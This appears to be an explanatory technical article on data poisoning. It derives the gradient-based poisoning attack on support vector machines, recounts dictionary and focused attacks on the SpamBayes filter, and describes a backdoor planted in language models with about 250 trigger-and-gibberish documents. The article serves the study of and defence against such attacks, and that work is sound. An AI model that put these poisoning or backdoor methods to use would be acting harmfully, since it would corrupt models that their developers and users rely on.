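# Optimized Poisoning of Support Vector Machines and Simple Trigger Poisoning of Language Models

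## What is data poisoning, and what is being compared here?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attack is practical because many systems learn from data that strangers supply. For example, malware detectors train on samples collected from the open internet, and language models train on web pages that anyone can write.

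Two published poisoning attacks look very different. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, trained a support vector machine, a kind of classifier, on 100 images of handwritten digits and added one more image. They used gradients through the trained classifier to search for the pixels that would do the most damage. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, added 250 documents to language models' training text, which ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each document paired a trigger phrase with an unwanted behaviour and could be written without any calculation through a model.

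Both attacks exploit an assumption, shared by many learning methods, that the training data and the data the model is later used on come from the same distribution. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) call this stationarity in *The security of machine learning*. If it holds, a learner (the training algorithm and its settings, but not the data) can reasonably fit whatever data it receives. An attacker who writes part of the training data breaks the assumption, and the learner fits that part along with the rest.

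### The support vector machine

Take the task of telling images of a 7 from images of a 1. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 grey values, so it amounts to a list of 784 numbers, or a point $x$ in a space of 784 dimensions. Its label $y$ is $+1$ for one digit and $-1$ for the other. A support vector machine (SVM) in its simplest form computes a score

$$f(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

and assigns the class by the sign of the score. Training has to find the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. The points with a score of exactly zero form the boundary between the classes, which is a straight line if there are two features and a flat surface, a hyperplane, if there are 784.

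Many boundaries can usually separate the same training points. The SVM chooses the one farthest from the nearest points. That distance is the margin, and a wider margin generally means fewer mistakes on new inputs. If we scale the weights so that the nearest points score $+1$ and $-1$, the margin equals $1/\lVert w \rVert$, so maximizing the margin means minimizing $\lVert w \rVert$.

Real classes overlap, however, and a strict separating line may not exist. The usual SVM therefore lets training points violate the margin at a price. The price is the hinge loss, $\max(0,\ 1 - y f(x))$. For an image with label $+1$, a score of 2.3 costs nothing. A score of 0.4 costs 0.6 even though the sign is right, because the point lies inside the margin. A score of $-1.5$ costs 2.5. Put in terms of this loss, the training problem that Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support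 Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, set out is to minimize

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + C \sum_i \max(0,\ 1 - y_i f(x_i)).$$

The setting $C$ determines the relative weight of the two terms. A small $C$ favors a wide margin even if some training points fall inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary, and increasing $C$ shifts the boundary to fit those points better. The problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global optimum.

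$C$ has a second role, and this one bears directly on poisoning. At the solution every training point has a coefficient $\alpha_i$ between 0 and $C$, and the weights are a sum over the training points themselves: $w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$. The coefficient measures how hard a point pulls on the boundary. Three cases are possible:

- $\alpha_i = 0$: the point lies beyond the margin on its correct side and has no influence. Deleting it would leave the boundary where it is.
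- $0 < \alpha_i < C$: the point lies exactly on the margin and helps to hold the boundary in place.
- $\alpha_i = C$: the point violates the margin, either by lying inside it or by lying on the wrong side of the boundary altogether, and pulls as hard as the setting allows.

The 2012 paper calls these reserve points, margin support vectors and error support vectors. Because pixel values run only from 0 to 1, $C$ limits how much any single image can influence the solution. A poison point therefore has no effect if its coefficient is zero, but it can matter a good deal if its coefficient is positive and there are only 100 other points.

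SVMs can also draw curved boundaries by replacing the dot product between two points with a kernel, a function that measures their similarity. The digit experiment used the linear version.

### Language models and their labels

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of such predictions:

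$$p(\text{text}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid t_{<i}),$$

where $n$ is the length of the text in tokens, $t_i$ is the token at position $i$, and $t_{<i}$ stands for everything before it. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is large where the text surprised the model. The training algorithm goes through the corpus in batches and after each one nudges the parameters, of which there may be billions, towards a lower loss.

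Developers train language models in two broad stages, as Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) describe in *Position*. In pretraining, the model trains on very large corpora of textbooks, academic papers, code and mainly web pages. The result is a base model, which can only continue text plausibly. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or agent that follows instructions. In instruction tuning, the model trains on pairs of a request and a good response. It still predicts the next token, but only the tokens of the response count towards the loss. In preference tuning, each request comes with a preferred and a rejected response, and training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Developers may also use reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal scores the model's own outputs. Any such further training of an existing model on a smaller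 dataset is also called fine-tuning.

These two kinds of learning get their labels differently. Each image used to train an SVM has a separate label that someone has to assign. The 2012 attack lets the attacker choose this label, but in many real systems the attacker can't. Barreno and colleagues mention training data that people label carefully by hand. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) gives the example of malware classification, where an attacker can submit a file but antivirus signatures or other outside methods decide its label. Researchers call poisoning without control over the labels clean-label poisoning.

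Pretraining text has no separate label. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, each token serves as the label for the tokens before it. Whoever writes a document therefore also writes its labels. If a web page contains a phrase followed by a certain sort of text, the page supplies both the question and the answer used as correct when computing the loss. A developer's filters may remove the page, but no annotator corrects it. Similarly, the target response is the label in instruction tuning, so a contractor who writes responses for the developer also writes the labels.

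### Attacks through training data and their goals

Barreno and colleagues classified attacks on learning systems along three axes, the most basic of which separates causative from exploratory attacks. A causative attack influences learning through control over training data. An exploratory attack doesn't affect training but exploits mistakes the finished model already makes, as when a spammer misspells a telltale word to get past a filter. Later writers mostly call these two kinds of attack poisoning and evasion. The attacks that use the single image of a digit and the 250 documents are both causative.

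The other two axes concern what the attacker wants. One runs from targeted attacks, which aim at a particular input, to indiscriminate attacks, which aim at a broad class of inputs. The other separates violations of integrity, in which hostile input gets past the system, from violations of availability, in which the owner loses the use of the system. A spammer could violate a spam filter's integrity by rearranging the words of a sales pitch planned for next month into a harmless message and sending it while the filter is collecting training data. The filter would learn to treat these words as innocent and later let the pitch through. An attacker could violate the filter's availability by sending spam stuffed with words from ordinary correspondence. The filter would learn to associate those words with spam and start to block legitimate mail.

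In what follows, an availability attack is poisoning meant to make the model worse on ordinary inputs. The 2012 attack fits this description: its attacker wants the SVM to misclassify digits in general and does not care which ones. (Barreno and colleagues tied availability mainly to false alarms, whereas the 2014 chapter on SVM security counts errors of both kinds.)

A backdoor is a planted behaviour, called the payload, that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, such as a phrase in a prompt. NIST dates the first backdoor poisoning attack to 2017, when Gu and colleagues put a small patch on some of a classifier's training images and relabelled those images with a class of their choosing. The classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class.

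Backdoor and availability attacks differ in what they require and how easily they are detected. Someone who plants a backdoor needs the model to keep working normally for everyone else, since a visibly broken model will not stay in service. Someone must also include the trigger in an input once the model is in use, which is why NIST singles out backdoors as the attacks that require control over test inputs as well as training data. An availability attack doesn't need this second step, but it shows up in the accuracy measures developers already watch, while an evaluation that doesn't include the trigger will miss a backdoor.

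Souly and colleagues' main attack is a backdoor by the definitions above, because the model is supposed to produce gibberish only after the trigger and to write normally otherwise. They call it "denial-of-service" because its payload is gibberish. The name can mislead, since it suggests an attack on availability.

### What the attacker knows

The two attacks also assume that the attacker knows different things. *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 survey of the field by Biggio and Roli, divides an attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features (how a real object such as an email or an image becomes numbers), the learning algorithm (including the loss it minimizes), and the trained parameters. The terms white-box, grey-box and black-box describe how many of these the attacker has. An attacker who lacks one can often use a surrogate, meaning data or a model that stands in for the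 victim's.

| Setting | Training data | Features | Learning algorithm | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | known | known | known | known |
| Grey-box, surrogate data | similar data from another source | known | known | estimated from the surrogate data |
| Grey-box, surrogate learner | similar data from another source | known | replaced by a stand-in | estimated with the stand-in |
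| Black-box | not known exactly | not known exactly | not known | not known |

A black-box attacker still knows something about the target model. Biggio and Roli point out that an attacker who knows that a network tells animals apart also knows that its developers trained it on pictures of animals and that it takes pixels as input. Many black-box attackers can also query the finished model and learn from its answers.

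A poisoning attacker acts before the final model exists, so the column of trained parameters depends on whether the attacker can reproduce the training in advance. Someone who has the victim's data and algorithm can train the same SVM, add a candidate point, and see how the boundary moves. The 2012 attack assumes this access, which makes it white-box. Biggio and colleagues conceded that knowledge of the training data is generally unrealistic, but they defended the assumption as a worst-case analysis and suggested that a real attacker could draw a surrogate training set from the same distribution.

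Souly and colleagues define their threat model mostly by the attacker's capability. The attacker can alter a fixed number of training examples in any way and wants the backdoor to stay covert. Creating the documents doesn't require the victim's parameters, gradients, or answers to queries. This puts the attack at the black-box end of the scale above, and it requires less knowledge of the victim than many black-box attacks do.

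The two attacks differ in the model, the attacker's goal and the attacker's knowledge. The 2012 attack aims to do general damage to a small convex classifier and assumes full knowledge of the learner. The 2025 attack aims to plant a hidden, conditional behaviour in a large neural network and assumes almost no knowledge of it. Any of these differences, or some mixture of them, might explain why the first attacker calculates the poison and the second simply writes it. The three also occur in other combinations. NIST lists availability attacks on neural networks, backdoors in SVMs that classify malware, and a black-box attack that poisons a classifier just by mislabelling training examples. Comparing optimized and simple poisoning therefore requires considering model, goal and knowledge separately.

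## How does an optimized poisoning attack on a support vector machine work?

Earlier poisoning research mostly dealt with spam filters and simple anomaly detectors, which flag inputs unlike those seen before. Biggio and colleagues attacked the SVM, then among the most popular classifiers for security tasks such as malware detection. When one training point moves slightly, the trained SVM also changes slightly, and a formula gives the change. An attacker can use this formula to work out which way to move a poison point to make the classifier worse, move it, and repeat. The International Conference on Machine Learning gave the paper its Test of Time award in 2022. According to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022), the committee considered it one of the earliest and most impactful papers on poisoning.

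### The attacker's problem

The attacker adds a single point to the training set, with features $x_c$ and label $y_c$. The attacker chooses the label first and keeps it fixed, then searches only over the features, which for a digit are 784 pixel values. Biggio and colleagues call the label's class the attacking class and the other class the attacked class. If the poison is a picture of a 7 labeled "1", the 1s are the attacking class and the 7s are the attacked class.

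To measure the damage, the attacker draws a separate validation set of $m$ labelled examples from the same source as the training data and adds up the hinge loss of the poisoned SVM on them. The problem is to find

$$\max_{x_c}\ L(x_c) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max\bigl(0,\ 1 - y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\bigr)$$

subject to

$$f_{x_c} = \text{the SVM trained on } D_{\text{tr}} \cup \{(x_c, y_c)\}, \qquad x_{\text{lb}} \le x_c \le x_{\text{ub}}.$$

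$D_{\text{tr}}$ is the clean training set. The subscript on $f_{x_c}$ shows that the whole score function depends on where the poison lies. The bounds $x_{\text{lb}}$ and $x_{\text{ub}}$ keep each feature in a permitted range, such as 0 to 1 for a pixel.

This is a bilevel optimization problem, in which one optimization problem contains another. The attacker tries to maximize the model's loss on the validation data, but can influence the model only through training, which minimizes loss on the training data. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) expresses the 2012 attack and several of its successors in this form.

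The attacker wants the SVM to make more mistakes, but the number of mistakes is hard to optimize directly. It stays constant while the boundary moves between validation points and jumps when the boundary crosses one, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. The hinge loss is easier to optimize because it changes gradually, and it tends to rise when the number of mistakes does. The validation data are separate from the training data because the attacker wants the SVM to fail on new inputs, and training loss would be a biased measure of that.

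Although training an SVM is a convex problem, the attacker's problem is not convex. Moving the poison also changes the coefficients of other training points and the offset $b$, so the loss surface can have several peaks. Biggio and colleagues therefore use gradient ascent. From a starting point, they repeatedly compute the direction in which $L$ rises fastest and take a small step that way. This leads to a nearby peak, which may not be the highest.

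### How the SVM responds when the poison moves

The hard part is computing the gradient of the validation loss, because moving the poison point changes the training problem and therefore the classifier. One could estimate the gradient by changing each pixel in turn and retraining, but that would take 784 retrainings per step. The SVM's optimality conditions provide a faster way to compute it.

Write $g_i = y_i f(x_i) - 1$ for the amount by which training point $i$ clears the margin. In terms of the training data,

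$$g_i = \sum_j Q_{ij}\,\alpha_j + y_i b - 1, \qquad Q_{ij} = y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j).$$

The kernel $K$ is the dot product for a linear SVM. $Q_{ij}$ is the similarity of points $i$ and $j$, with its sign reversed if their labels differ. As before, $\alpha_j$ measures how hard point $j$ pulls on the boundary. Under the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, an SVM is optimal when every training point fits one row of the table below and $\sum_j y_j \alpha_j = 0$, which means the two classes pull equally hard in total.

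| Type of point | Clearance $g_i$ | Coefficient $\alpha_i$ | Effect of a tiny move of the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve point | above 0 | 0 | coefficient stays at 0 |
| Margin support vector | exactly 0 | between 0 and $C$ | coefficient adjusts to keep $g_i$ at 0 |
| Error support vector | below 0 | $C$ | coefficient stays at $C$ |

The last column follows from the second. A reserve point that clears the margin by 0.3 will still clear it after a tiny change, so its coefficient can stay at zero. Likewise, an error support vector will still fall short of the margin, so its coefficient can stay at its maximum. But a margin support vector has to remain exactly on the margin, and its coefficient must change to keep it there. As long as no point switches from one type to another, only the coefficients of the margin support vectors and the offset $b$ change in response to the poison, and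 they change smoothly.

Biggio and colleagues took this idea from *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning*, in which Cauwenberghs and Poggio developed it to add training points to an SVM one at a time. They called such changes "adiabatic", after physical processes slow enough for a system to stay in equilibrium throughout.

Now suppose that the poison is itself an error support vector, as a mislabelled point usually is, so that $\alpha_c = C$. Change one of its pixels slightly, and let a prime mark the resulting rate of change of each quantity. The margin support vectors must stay on the margin and the two classes must stay in balance, so

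$$Q_{ss}\,\alpha_s' + y_s\, b' + Q_{sc}'\,\alpha_c = 0, \qquad y_s^{\top}\alpha_s' = 0.$$

The subscript $s$ runs over the margin support vectors. $Q_{ss}$ contains their signed similarities to one another, $Q_{sc}$ contains their signed similarities to the poison, and $y_s$ contains their labels. The term $Q_{sc}'\,\alpha_c$ is the disturbance, the amount by which the moving poison would push the margin support vectors off the margin if nothing else changed. The terms with $\alpha_s'$ and $b'$ are the correction that keeps them on the margin.

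These equations are linear, with one equation for each margin support vector and one for the balance between the classes. The unknowns are equally many, and the solution is

$$\begin{bmatrix} \alpha_s' \\ b' \end{bmatrix} = -\,\alpha_c \begin{bmatrix} Q_{ss} & y_s \\ y_s^{\top} & 0 \end{bmatrix}^{-1} \begin{bmatrix} Q_{sc}' \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The matrix is the same for all 784 pixels, so the attacker inverts it only once per step. The number of margin support vectors determines the matrix's size and cannot exceed the number of training points.

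The general name for this technique is implicit differentiation: replace the training problem by the conditions that its solution satisfies, and differentiate those. As Muñoz-González and colleagues explain, it suits learners with a convex training problem, where any solution of the conditions is a global optimum, and it needs that optimum to good numerical accuracy. (They developed a different way to get the gradient for neural networks.)

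A small example shows how an SVM responds to a poisoning point. The training set has a negative point at $(-1, 0)$ and positive points at $(1, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0)$, and $C = 1$. The trained SVM separates the classes along the vertical line $x_1 = -0.25$. The attacker then adds a copy of the point at $(0.5, 0)$ with a negative label. No boundary can classify both points at $(0.5, 0)$ correctly, so after retraining both are error support vectors with coefficient 1. The other two points lie on the margin with coefficient 0.5 each, and the boundary moves to $x_1 = 0$.

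If the attacker moves the copy a distance $p$ to the right, the coefficients of the two margin points rise by $p/2$ each to keep those points on the margin. This correction cancels the disturbance completely, so the boundary stays where it was. If the attacker instead moves the copy up to $(0.5, q)$, the margin points need no correction, the weight vector becomes $(1, -q)$, and the boundary tilts to the line $x_1 = q x_2$. A positive validation point at $(0.2, 1)$ has a score of 0.2 when $q = 0$ but $-0.3$ when $q = 0.5$, so the SVM now misclassifies it. The tilt grows in proportion to $q$ until $q$ is about 1.22, when the copy reaches the margin and changes type, and the attacker has to set up the equations again.

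### The gradient

With the response in hand, the effect on validation point $k$ is

$$g_k' = \underbrace{Q_{kc}'\,\alpha_c}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{Q_{ks}\,\alpha_s'}_{\text{through the margin points}} + \underbrace{y_k\, b'}_{\text{through the offset}} .$$

The direct term exists because the poison is part of the classifier. When the poison moves, its similarity to point $k$ changes, while its weight in the score stays the same. The second term accounts for the resulting changes in the other coefficients, and the third accounts for the shift in the offset. Only validation points with a positive hinge loss contribute to the gradient of $L$, since a point that clears the margin has zero loss and will still have zero loss after the poison moves slightly.

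Adding up and substituting the solution of the linear system gives the formula that drives the attack:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_c} = -\,\alpha_c \sum_{k:\, g_k < 0} \left( \frac{\partial Q_{kc}}{\partial x_c} + M_k \frac{\partial Q_{sc}}{\partial x_c} \right),$$

$$M_k = -\frac{1}{\zeta}\Bigl( Q_{ks}\bigl(\zeta Q_{ss}^{-1} - v v^{\top}\bigr) + y_k v^{\top} \Bigr), \qquad v = Q_{ss}^{-1} y_s, \qquad \zeta = y_s^{\top} v .$$

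$M_k$ is a row of weights, one for each margin support vector, and it combines both indirect routes by which the poison affects point $k$. The vector $v$ and the number $\zeta$ are shorthand from inverting the matrix. The minus sign in front is needed because a validation point's loss goes up when its clearance goes down. Biggio and colleagues left it out of the printed formula in 2012 and 2014, but a simplified version in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2019) has the right sign.

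For a linear SVM the formula has a simple geometric meaning. Take the flat surface that passes through all the margin support vectors, and let $\hat{x}_k$ be the point on it closest to the validation point $x_k$. The gradient then equals

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_c} = -\,\alpha_c\, y_c \sum_{k:\, g_k < 0} y_k\,(x_k - \hat{x}_k).$$

The scores of the margin support vectors are fixed at $+1$ and $-1$, which fixes the score of every point on the surface through them. The poison can therefore change the score of $x_k$ only through the part of $x_k$ perpendicular to that surface. In the three-point example, the surface was the horizontal axis, so moving the copy sideways did nothing and moving it up tilted the boundary. With 100 training images, the surface can cover at most 99 of the 784 dimensions of the digit problem, or 100 if the poison also lies on the margin. This leaves at least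 684 dimensions in which a single poison image can affect scores.

The factor $\alpha_c$ multiplies the whole gradient. If the poison is a reserve point, its coefficient $\alpha_c$ is zero, so the gradient is also zero and the attacker can't use it to decide which way to move the poison. If the poison violates the margin, $\alpha_c$ equals $C$. Demontis and colleagues point out that the coefficient is larger when the model is weakly regularized, which for an SVM means a high $C$, and they connect this with greater vulnerability to poisoning.

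### The algorithm

The complete attack is a loop around this formula:

1. Train an SVM on the clean training data.
2. Copy a point of the attacked class and flip its label. This is the initial poison.
3. Add the poison to the training data and update the SVM.
4. Compute the gradient on the validation data and scale it to length 1.
5. Move the poison a fixed small distance $t$ along the gradient. If it leaves the permitted range, put it back on the edge of the range.
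6. Return to step 3 with the moved poison, and stop when a round increases the validation loss by less than a small threshold.

The attack starts from a mislabelled copy to reduce the risk that the search halts early. In principle, any point deep enough inside the attacking class's margin will work, but a point too close to the edge can become a reserve point as it moves. The SVM then classifies it as labelled and beyond the margin, so its coefficient drops to zero and the search halts. A copy of an ordinary 7 labelled "1" starts far from that condition.

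For step 3, Biggio and colleagues used the incremental procedure of Cauwenberghs and Poggio. It starts the new point's coefficient at zero and raises it, using the linear system to keep all the old points in equilibrium. It stops when the new point reaches the margin or its coefficient reaches $C$. The procedure has to detect whenever an old point changes type, for instance because its coefficient has fallen to zero, and update the matrix before continuing. The result is the exact SVM solution. On a small problem, an attacker could just as well retrain from scratch in each round.

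The small fixed step is a compromise. The gradient is valid only while every point keeps its type, and it is hard to predict how far the poison can move before one changes. The standard remedy is a line search, which tries several step lengths along the gradient and keeps the best. But each trial needs a new SVM solution, and Biggio and colleagues judged that this took too much computation for long steps, so they took many tiny ones. They listed a better choice of step as future work. Demontis and colleagues later used a line search with at most 20 iterations each time, and typically needed about a hundred rounds.

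The permitted range matters most for linear SVMs. The weight vector contains the term $\alpha_c y_c x_c$. $C$ limits the coefficient $\alpha_c$, but nothing in the training problem limits $x_c$, so an attacker can gain more influence by increasing the size of the feature values. Without a permitted range, the loss has no maximum and the search would never end. In 2012, Biggio and colleagues stopped the search when the poison point moved too far from the training data. By 2014 they had included the range in the attacker's optimization problem, as above.

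Other kernels require only one substitution. The poison's position enters the gradient through the derivatives of its similarity to other points, and those are easy to write down:

| Kernel | $K(x_i, x_c)$ | Derivative with respect to $x_c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $x_i \cdot x_c$ | $x_i$ |
| Polynomial | $(x_i \cdot x_c + R)^d$ | $d\,(x_i \cdot x_c + R)^{d-1}\, x_i$ |
| Radial basis function (RBF) | $e^{-\gamma \lVert x_i - x_c \rVert^2}$ | $2\gamma\, K(x_i, x_c)\,(x_i - x_c)$ |

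An SVM with a curved boundary has a linear boundary in a different, often much larger, feature space. Earlier methods against such classifiers constructed the attack point in that space, but an attacker has no practical way to turn an arbitrary point there back into an input. The 2012 method adjusts the input directly, so each step yields a vector of pixel values.

### Two clouds of points

Biggio and colleagues first ran the attack on artificial data with only two features. Each class followed a Gaussian distribution with a variance of 0.6 in every direction, centred on $(-1.5, 0)$ for the negative class and $(1.5, 0)$ for the positive class. A vertical boundary halfway between the centres would misclassify about 3% of points. The training set had 25 points per class, the validation set had 500 per class, and $C$ was 1.

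The negative class was the attacking class, so the loop began by copying a random positive point from the right-hand cloud and labeling the copy negative. This gave the SVM 51 training points. The loop then moved the poison in small steps in the direction of rising validation loss, and the SVM adjusted after each one. For the linear SVM, Biggio and colleagues confined the poison to a square from $-4$ to $4$ in both features. The poison ended in a corner of the square, as expected when the loss keeps rising outwards. With an RBF kernel, a point's influence fades with distance, so moving the poison infinitely far away gains nothing. There the poison ended at a good local maximum of the hinge loss, which also happened to give the highest classification error in the area.

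When the data has only two features, the search can be checked by brute force. Biggio and colleagues placed the poison at each location on a map of the area, trained an SVM for each, and recorded the validation loss and the error. The maps showed that the search had found reasonably good peaks. They also showed that high hinge loss and high error occurred in much the same places, which supports using hinge loss in place of error. Digits can't be mapped this way because, even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be $2^{784}$ images to try.

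### Handwritten digits

The main experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and three tasks: telling 7 from 1, 9 from 8 and 4 from 0. For each task, Biggio and colleagues randomly drew 100 training images and 500 validation images and trained a linear SVM with $C = 1$. They measured the final error on MNIST's test images, which the attack did not use.

In runs described as exemplary, one poison image, about 1% of the training data, raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The image started as a correctly drawn digit with the wrong label, so the error in the first round shows the effect of a simpler attack, flipping one random label. The error after optimization was much higher.

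Each image also came to look recognizably more like the class on its label and less like the attacked class it came from. The bottom of the 7 straightened to look more like a 1, the lower part of the 9 became rounder, like an 8, and the 4 gained a ring of noise that resembled a 0.

In their 2014 chapter on SVM security, Biggio and colleagues explained that, for each run behind the 15–20% figure, they had started the search five times and kept the best result. When they instead averaged over many random training sets without restarts, the attacker needed to control at least 4–6% of the training data to cause an error of 15–20%. The error still rose steadily with the share of poison, but the variance was high, which they attributed to the small training and validation sets. In that experiment they added the poison images one at a time, optimizing each against a training set that included the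 earlier ones. Optimizing them all together might have done more damage.

Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) repeated the attack on the same digits in *The Hammer and the Nut*, testing 9 against 8 and 4 against 0 with 400 training images and 1,000 validation images. Accuracy again fell steadily as they added poison, though the size of the effect differed from the earlier results. It fell further with $C = 100$ than with $C = 1$, as one would expect, because $C$ caps each point's influence. They also objected to the computation needed to retrain the model so many times, and proposed a heuristic that needs less.

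In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) objected that some earlier experiments had used very small datasets, such as heavily subsampled MNIST, and had not compared competing attacks. They tested four newer attacks on linear SVMs, adding poison equal to 3% of the clean training data. For distinguishing the digits 7 and 1, the strongest attack raised the error from 1.2% to only 3.6%. They considered an attack effective if the error rose by more percentage points than the percentage of poison added, so this 2.4-point rise fell short. On the Enron collection of spam and ordinary email, the same amount of poison raised the error by 31.9 points from a base of 2.9%.

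They explain this more by the data than by the attack. Poisoning a linear classifier is hard when the two classes lie far apart relative to their spread, and when the permitted range doesn't let a poison point reach far in the direction that matters to the classifier. The ratio of separation to spread is 6.25 for 1s and 7s and 1.18 for the Enron emails. They also prove a result that fits this explanation, which is that even the best possible attack cannot push the error above the clean model's loss plus the poison budget times the loss of the most extreme permitted point.

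These results suggest that the most quoted number from 2012 depends heavily on the use of only 100 training images. With more clean data, more images counteract each poison image, and the margin support vectors can constrain more of the directions in which it could move the boundary. The experiment shows that one optimized point can severely reduce the accuracy of a small linear SVM and that it does far more harm than the same point before optimization. It is weaker evidence about how much damage 1% of poison does in general.

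In 2014 Biggio and colleagues also considered whether a different loss would help the defender. Unlike the hinge loss, a bounded loss such as the ramp loss stops rising at some level, which limits how much any single point can affect the outcome. However, training is then no longer convex and takes more computation.

### What the computation consumed

The attacker used the following information:

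- The clean training set. Each round retrains the SVM on it, and the linear system requires the margin support vectors and their labels.
- The learning algorithm and the value of $C$. They determine which points lie on the margin and how hard the poison can pull.
- The kernel and its parameters, which supply the derivatives.
- Labelled validation data from the same distribution as the data the SVM will face.

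The list omits the trained parameters because the attacker can reproduce them from the first three items. The attack also does not need any outputs from the victim's finished model.

Besides having information, the attacker must be able to choose the poison's label and produce a real object with the computed features. Many real systems do not allow control over labels, and Biggio and colleagues call this assumption an important practical limitation. Producing the object is trivial for digits, because the features are the pixels. But if a spam filter turns each email into word counts, the attacker has to calculate the ideal counts and then write an email that has them.

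Biggio and colleagues called knowledge of the training data "generally, an unrealistic assumption" but defended it as a worst-case analysis. The defence is reasonable, since a designer who wants to know how badly an SVM could fail should not assume the attacker lacks this knowledge. But the analysis is worst-case only in what the attacker knows. The search optimizes one point at a time, with a label chosen in advance, and finds only a local maximum, so a better search with the same knowledge might do more damage than the experiments recorded.

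It is still difficult to establish the most damage a poisoning attack could do. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, studied logistic regression, a close relative of the SVM whose training problem always has a single solution. They fixed the number and labels of the poison points and reformulated the attacker's problem so that a general-purpose solver could compute an upper bound on the damage. On most of their eight datasets, poison found by local search made the classifier's predictions worse. The reformulation gave much tighter bounds than a direct approach did in the same time, but proving that a given set of poison points is the best possible remained difficult.

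## Did the attacker really need optimization and knowledge of the learner?

Early poisoning did not always require optimization or detailed knowledge of the victim. The 2012 attack on the digit classifier used the victim's training data, its learning algorithm and its value of $C$, but in 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues had already made a popular spam filter unusable with emails that contained little besides a long list of words. Blaine Nelson was also one of the 2012 paper's three authors, so the team knew that hand-made poison could work and had some other reason to compute theirs.

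### A dictionary against a spam filter

The filter was SpamBayes, which people had downloaded more than 700,000 times. It learns from emails labelled as spam or ham (legitimate mail) and classifies new ones as spam, ham or unsure. Nelson and colleagues imagined an organization that retrains the filter regularly, perhaps weekly, on all the mail its users receive, so an outsider can add training data by sending email. They let the attacker write the body of each email but not its headers, and assumed that the filter would always train on the attack emails as spam. Since that label is correct, this attacker doesn't need the control over labels that the 2012 attack assumes.

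SpamBayes scores each word separately. Let $s_w$ be the share of spam training emails that contain the word $w$, and $h_w$ the share of ham emails that contain it. The word's raw spam score is

$$P(w) = \frac{s_w}{s_w + h_w}.$$

The filter moves the scores of rare words towards a default value. It then combines the scores of an email's most informative words into one score for the email.

In the dictionary attack, every attack email contains an entire dictionary. Suppose the filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham emails, and some word occurs in 2 of the spam emails and 40 of the ham emails. Its score is about 0.05, which makes it strong evidence of ham. If the attacker adds 101 emails, about 1% of the training set, the word is in 103 of 5,101 spam emails and its score rises to about 0.72. The same happens to thousands of other words. The attack needs few emails because most words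 are rare in ordinary mail, so a hundred extra occurrences outweigh what the filter had learned about them.

Nelson and colleagues tested two word lists on a public collection of emails built around mail from the company Enron. One list was an English dictionary of 98,568 words. The other held the 90,000 most frequent words in posts to Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, including slang and misspellings that the dictionary lacked. When attack emails made up 1% of the training set, the Usenet list caused the filter to misclassify 36% of ham. The dictionary did less damage, but still enough that most users would have gained nothing by keeping the filter. The attack was larger than the 1% figure suggests. When attack emails made up 2% of the messages, they contained six to seven times as many tokens as all the original mail.

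A second attack, the focused attack, is meant to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker fills spam with words that the bid probably contains, such as the names of the competing company and its products. Nelson and colleagues tested this on an inbox of 5,000 emails with 20 different target emails. When the attacker guessed each word of the target with a probability of 30% and sent 300 emails, the attack changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. When the attacker guessed half the words and sent only 100 emails, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

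Both attacks follow from how SpamBayes scores email. Including a word in an attack email raises that word's score and doesn't change what the attacker gains by including other words. Raising a word's score never lowers the score of an email that contains it, so adding words to the attack can only help. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's future mail should therefore include every possible word, while one who knows the target email can do equally well with just the words in it. This is an optimization problem, but the attacker can solve it by this reasoning, without computing a gradient.

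Showing that the attack is a good one required knowledge of the learner, because the argument relies on the filter's scoring rule. Carrying out the attack requires much less, since the attacker only has to know what language the victim's mail is in and guess that the filter learns from words, and needs none of the victim's training emails. BogoFilter and one component of SpamAssassin used the same learning method, and Nelson and colleagues expected the attacks to work on them too, though perhaps not equally well.

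The crude design did make the dictionary attack easy to catch. Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence that trains small filters with and without each new email and rejects the email if it makes the filter noticeably worse on other mail. In a preliminary test, the defence caught every dictionary email without flagging any ordinary spam. But it couldn't identify the focused attack's emails, because they affect how the filter classifies a message that hasn't arrived yet.

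### Poison computed on another model

The best poison for an SVM is harder to guess, because the training points jointly determine the boundary and a change in one coefficient forces changes in others. But even if the attacker has to compute the poison, they may not need the victim's own data or learner to do it. The data is often easier to replace than the learner. In their 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues described an attacker who records network traffic to imitate an intrusion detector's training set, but they left the experiment to future work.

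Demontis and colleagues later studied a black-box attacker that knows which features the victim uses, but doesn't know the training data or type of classifier and can't query the classifier. The attacker instead collects data from the same distribution, trains a surrogate classifier on it and computes the poison against the surrogate. The poison transfers if it also damages the target, which is the classifier the victim trains.

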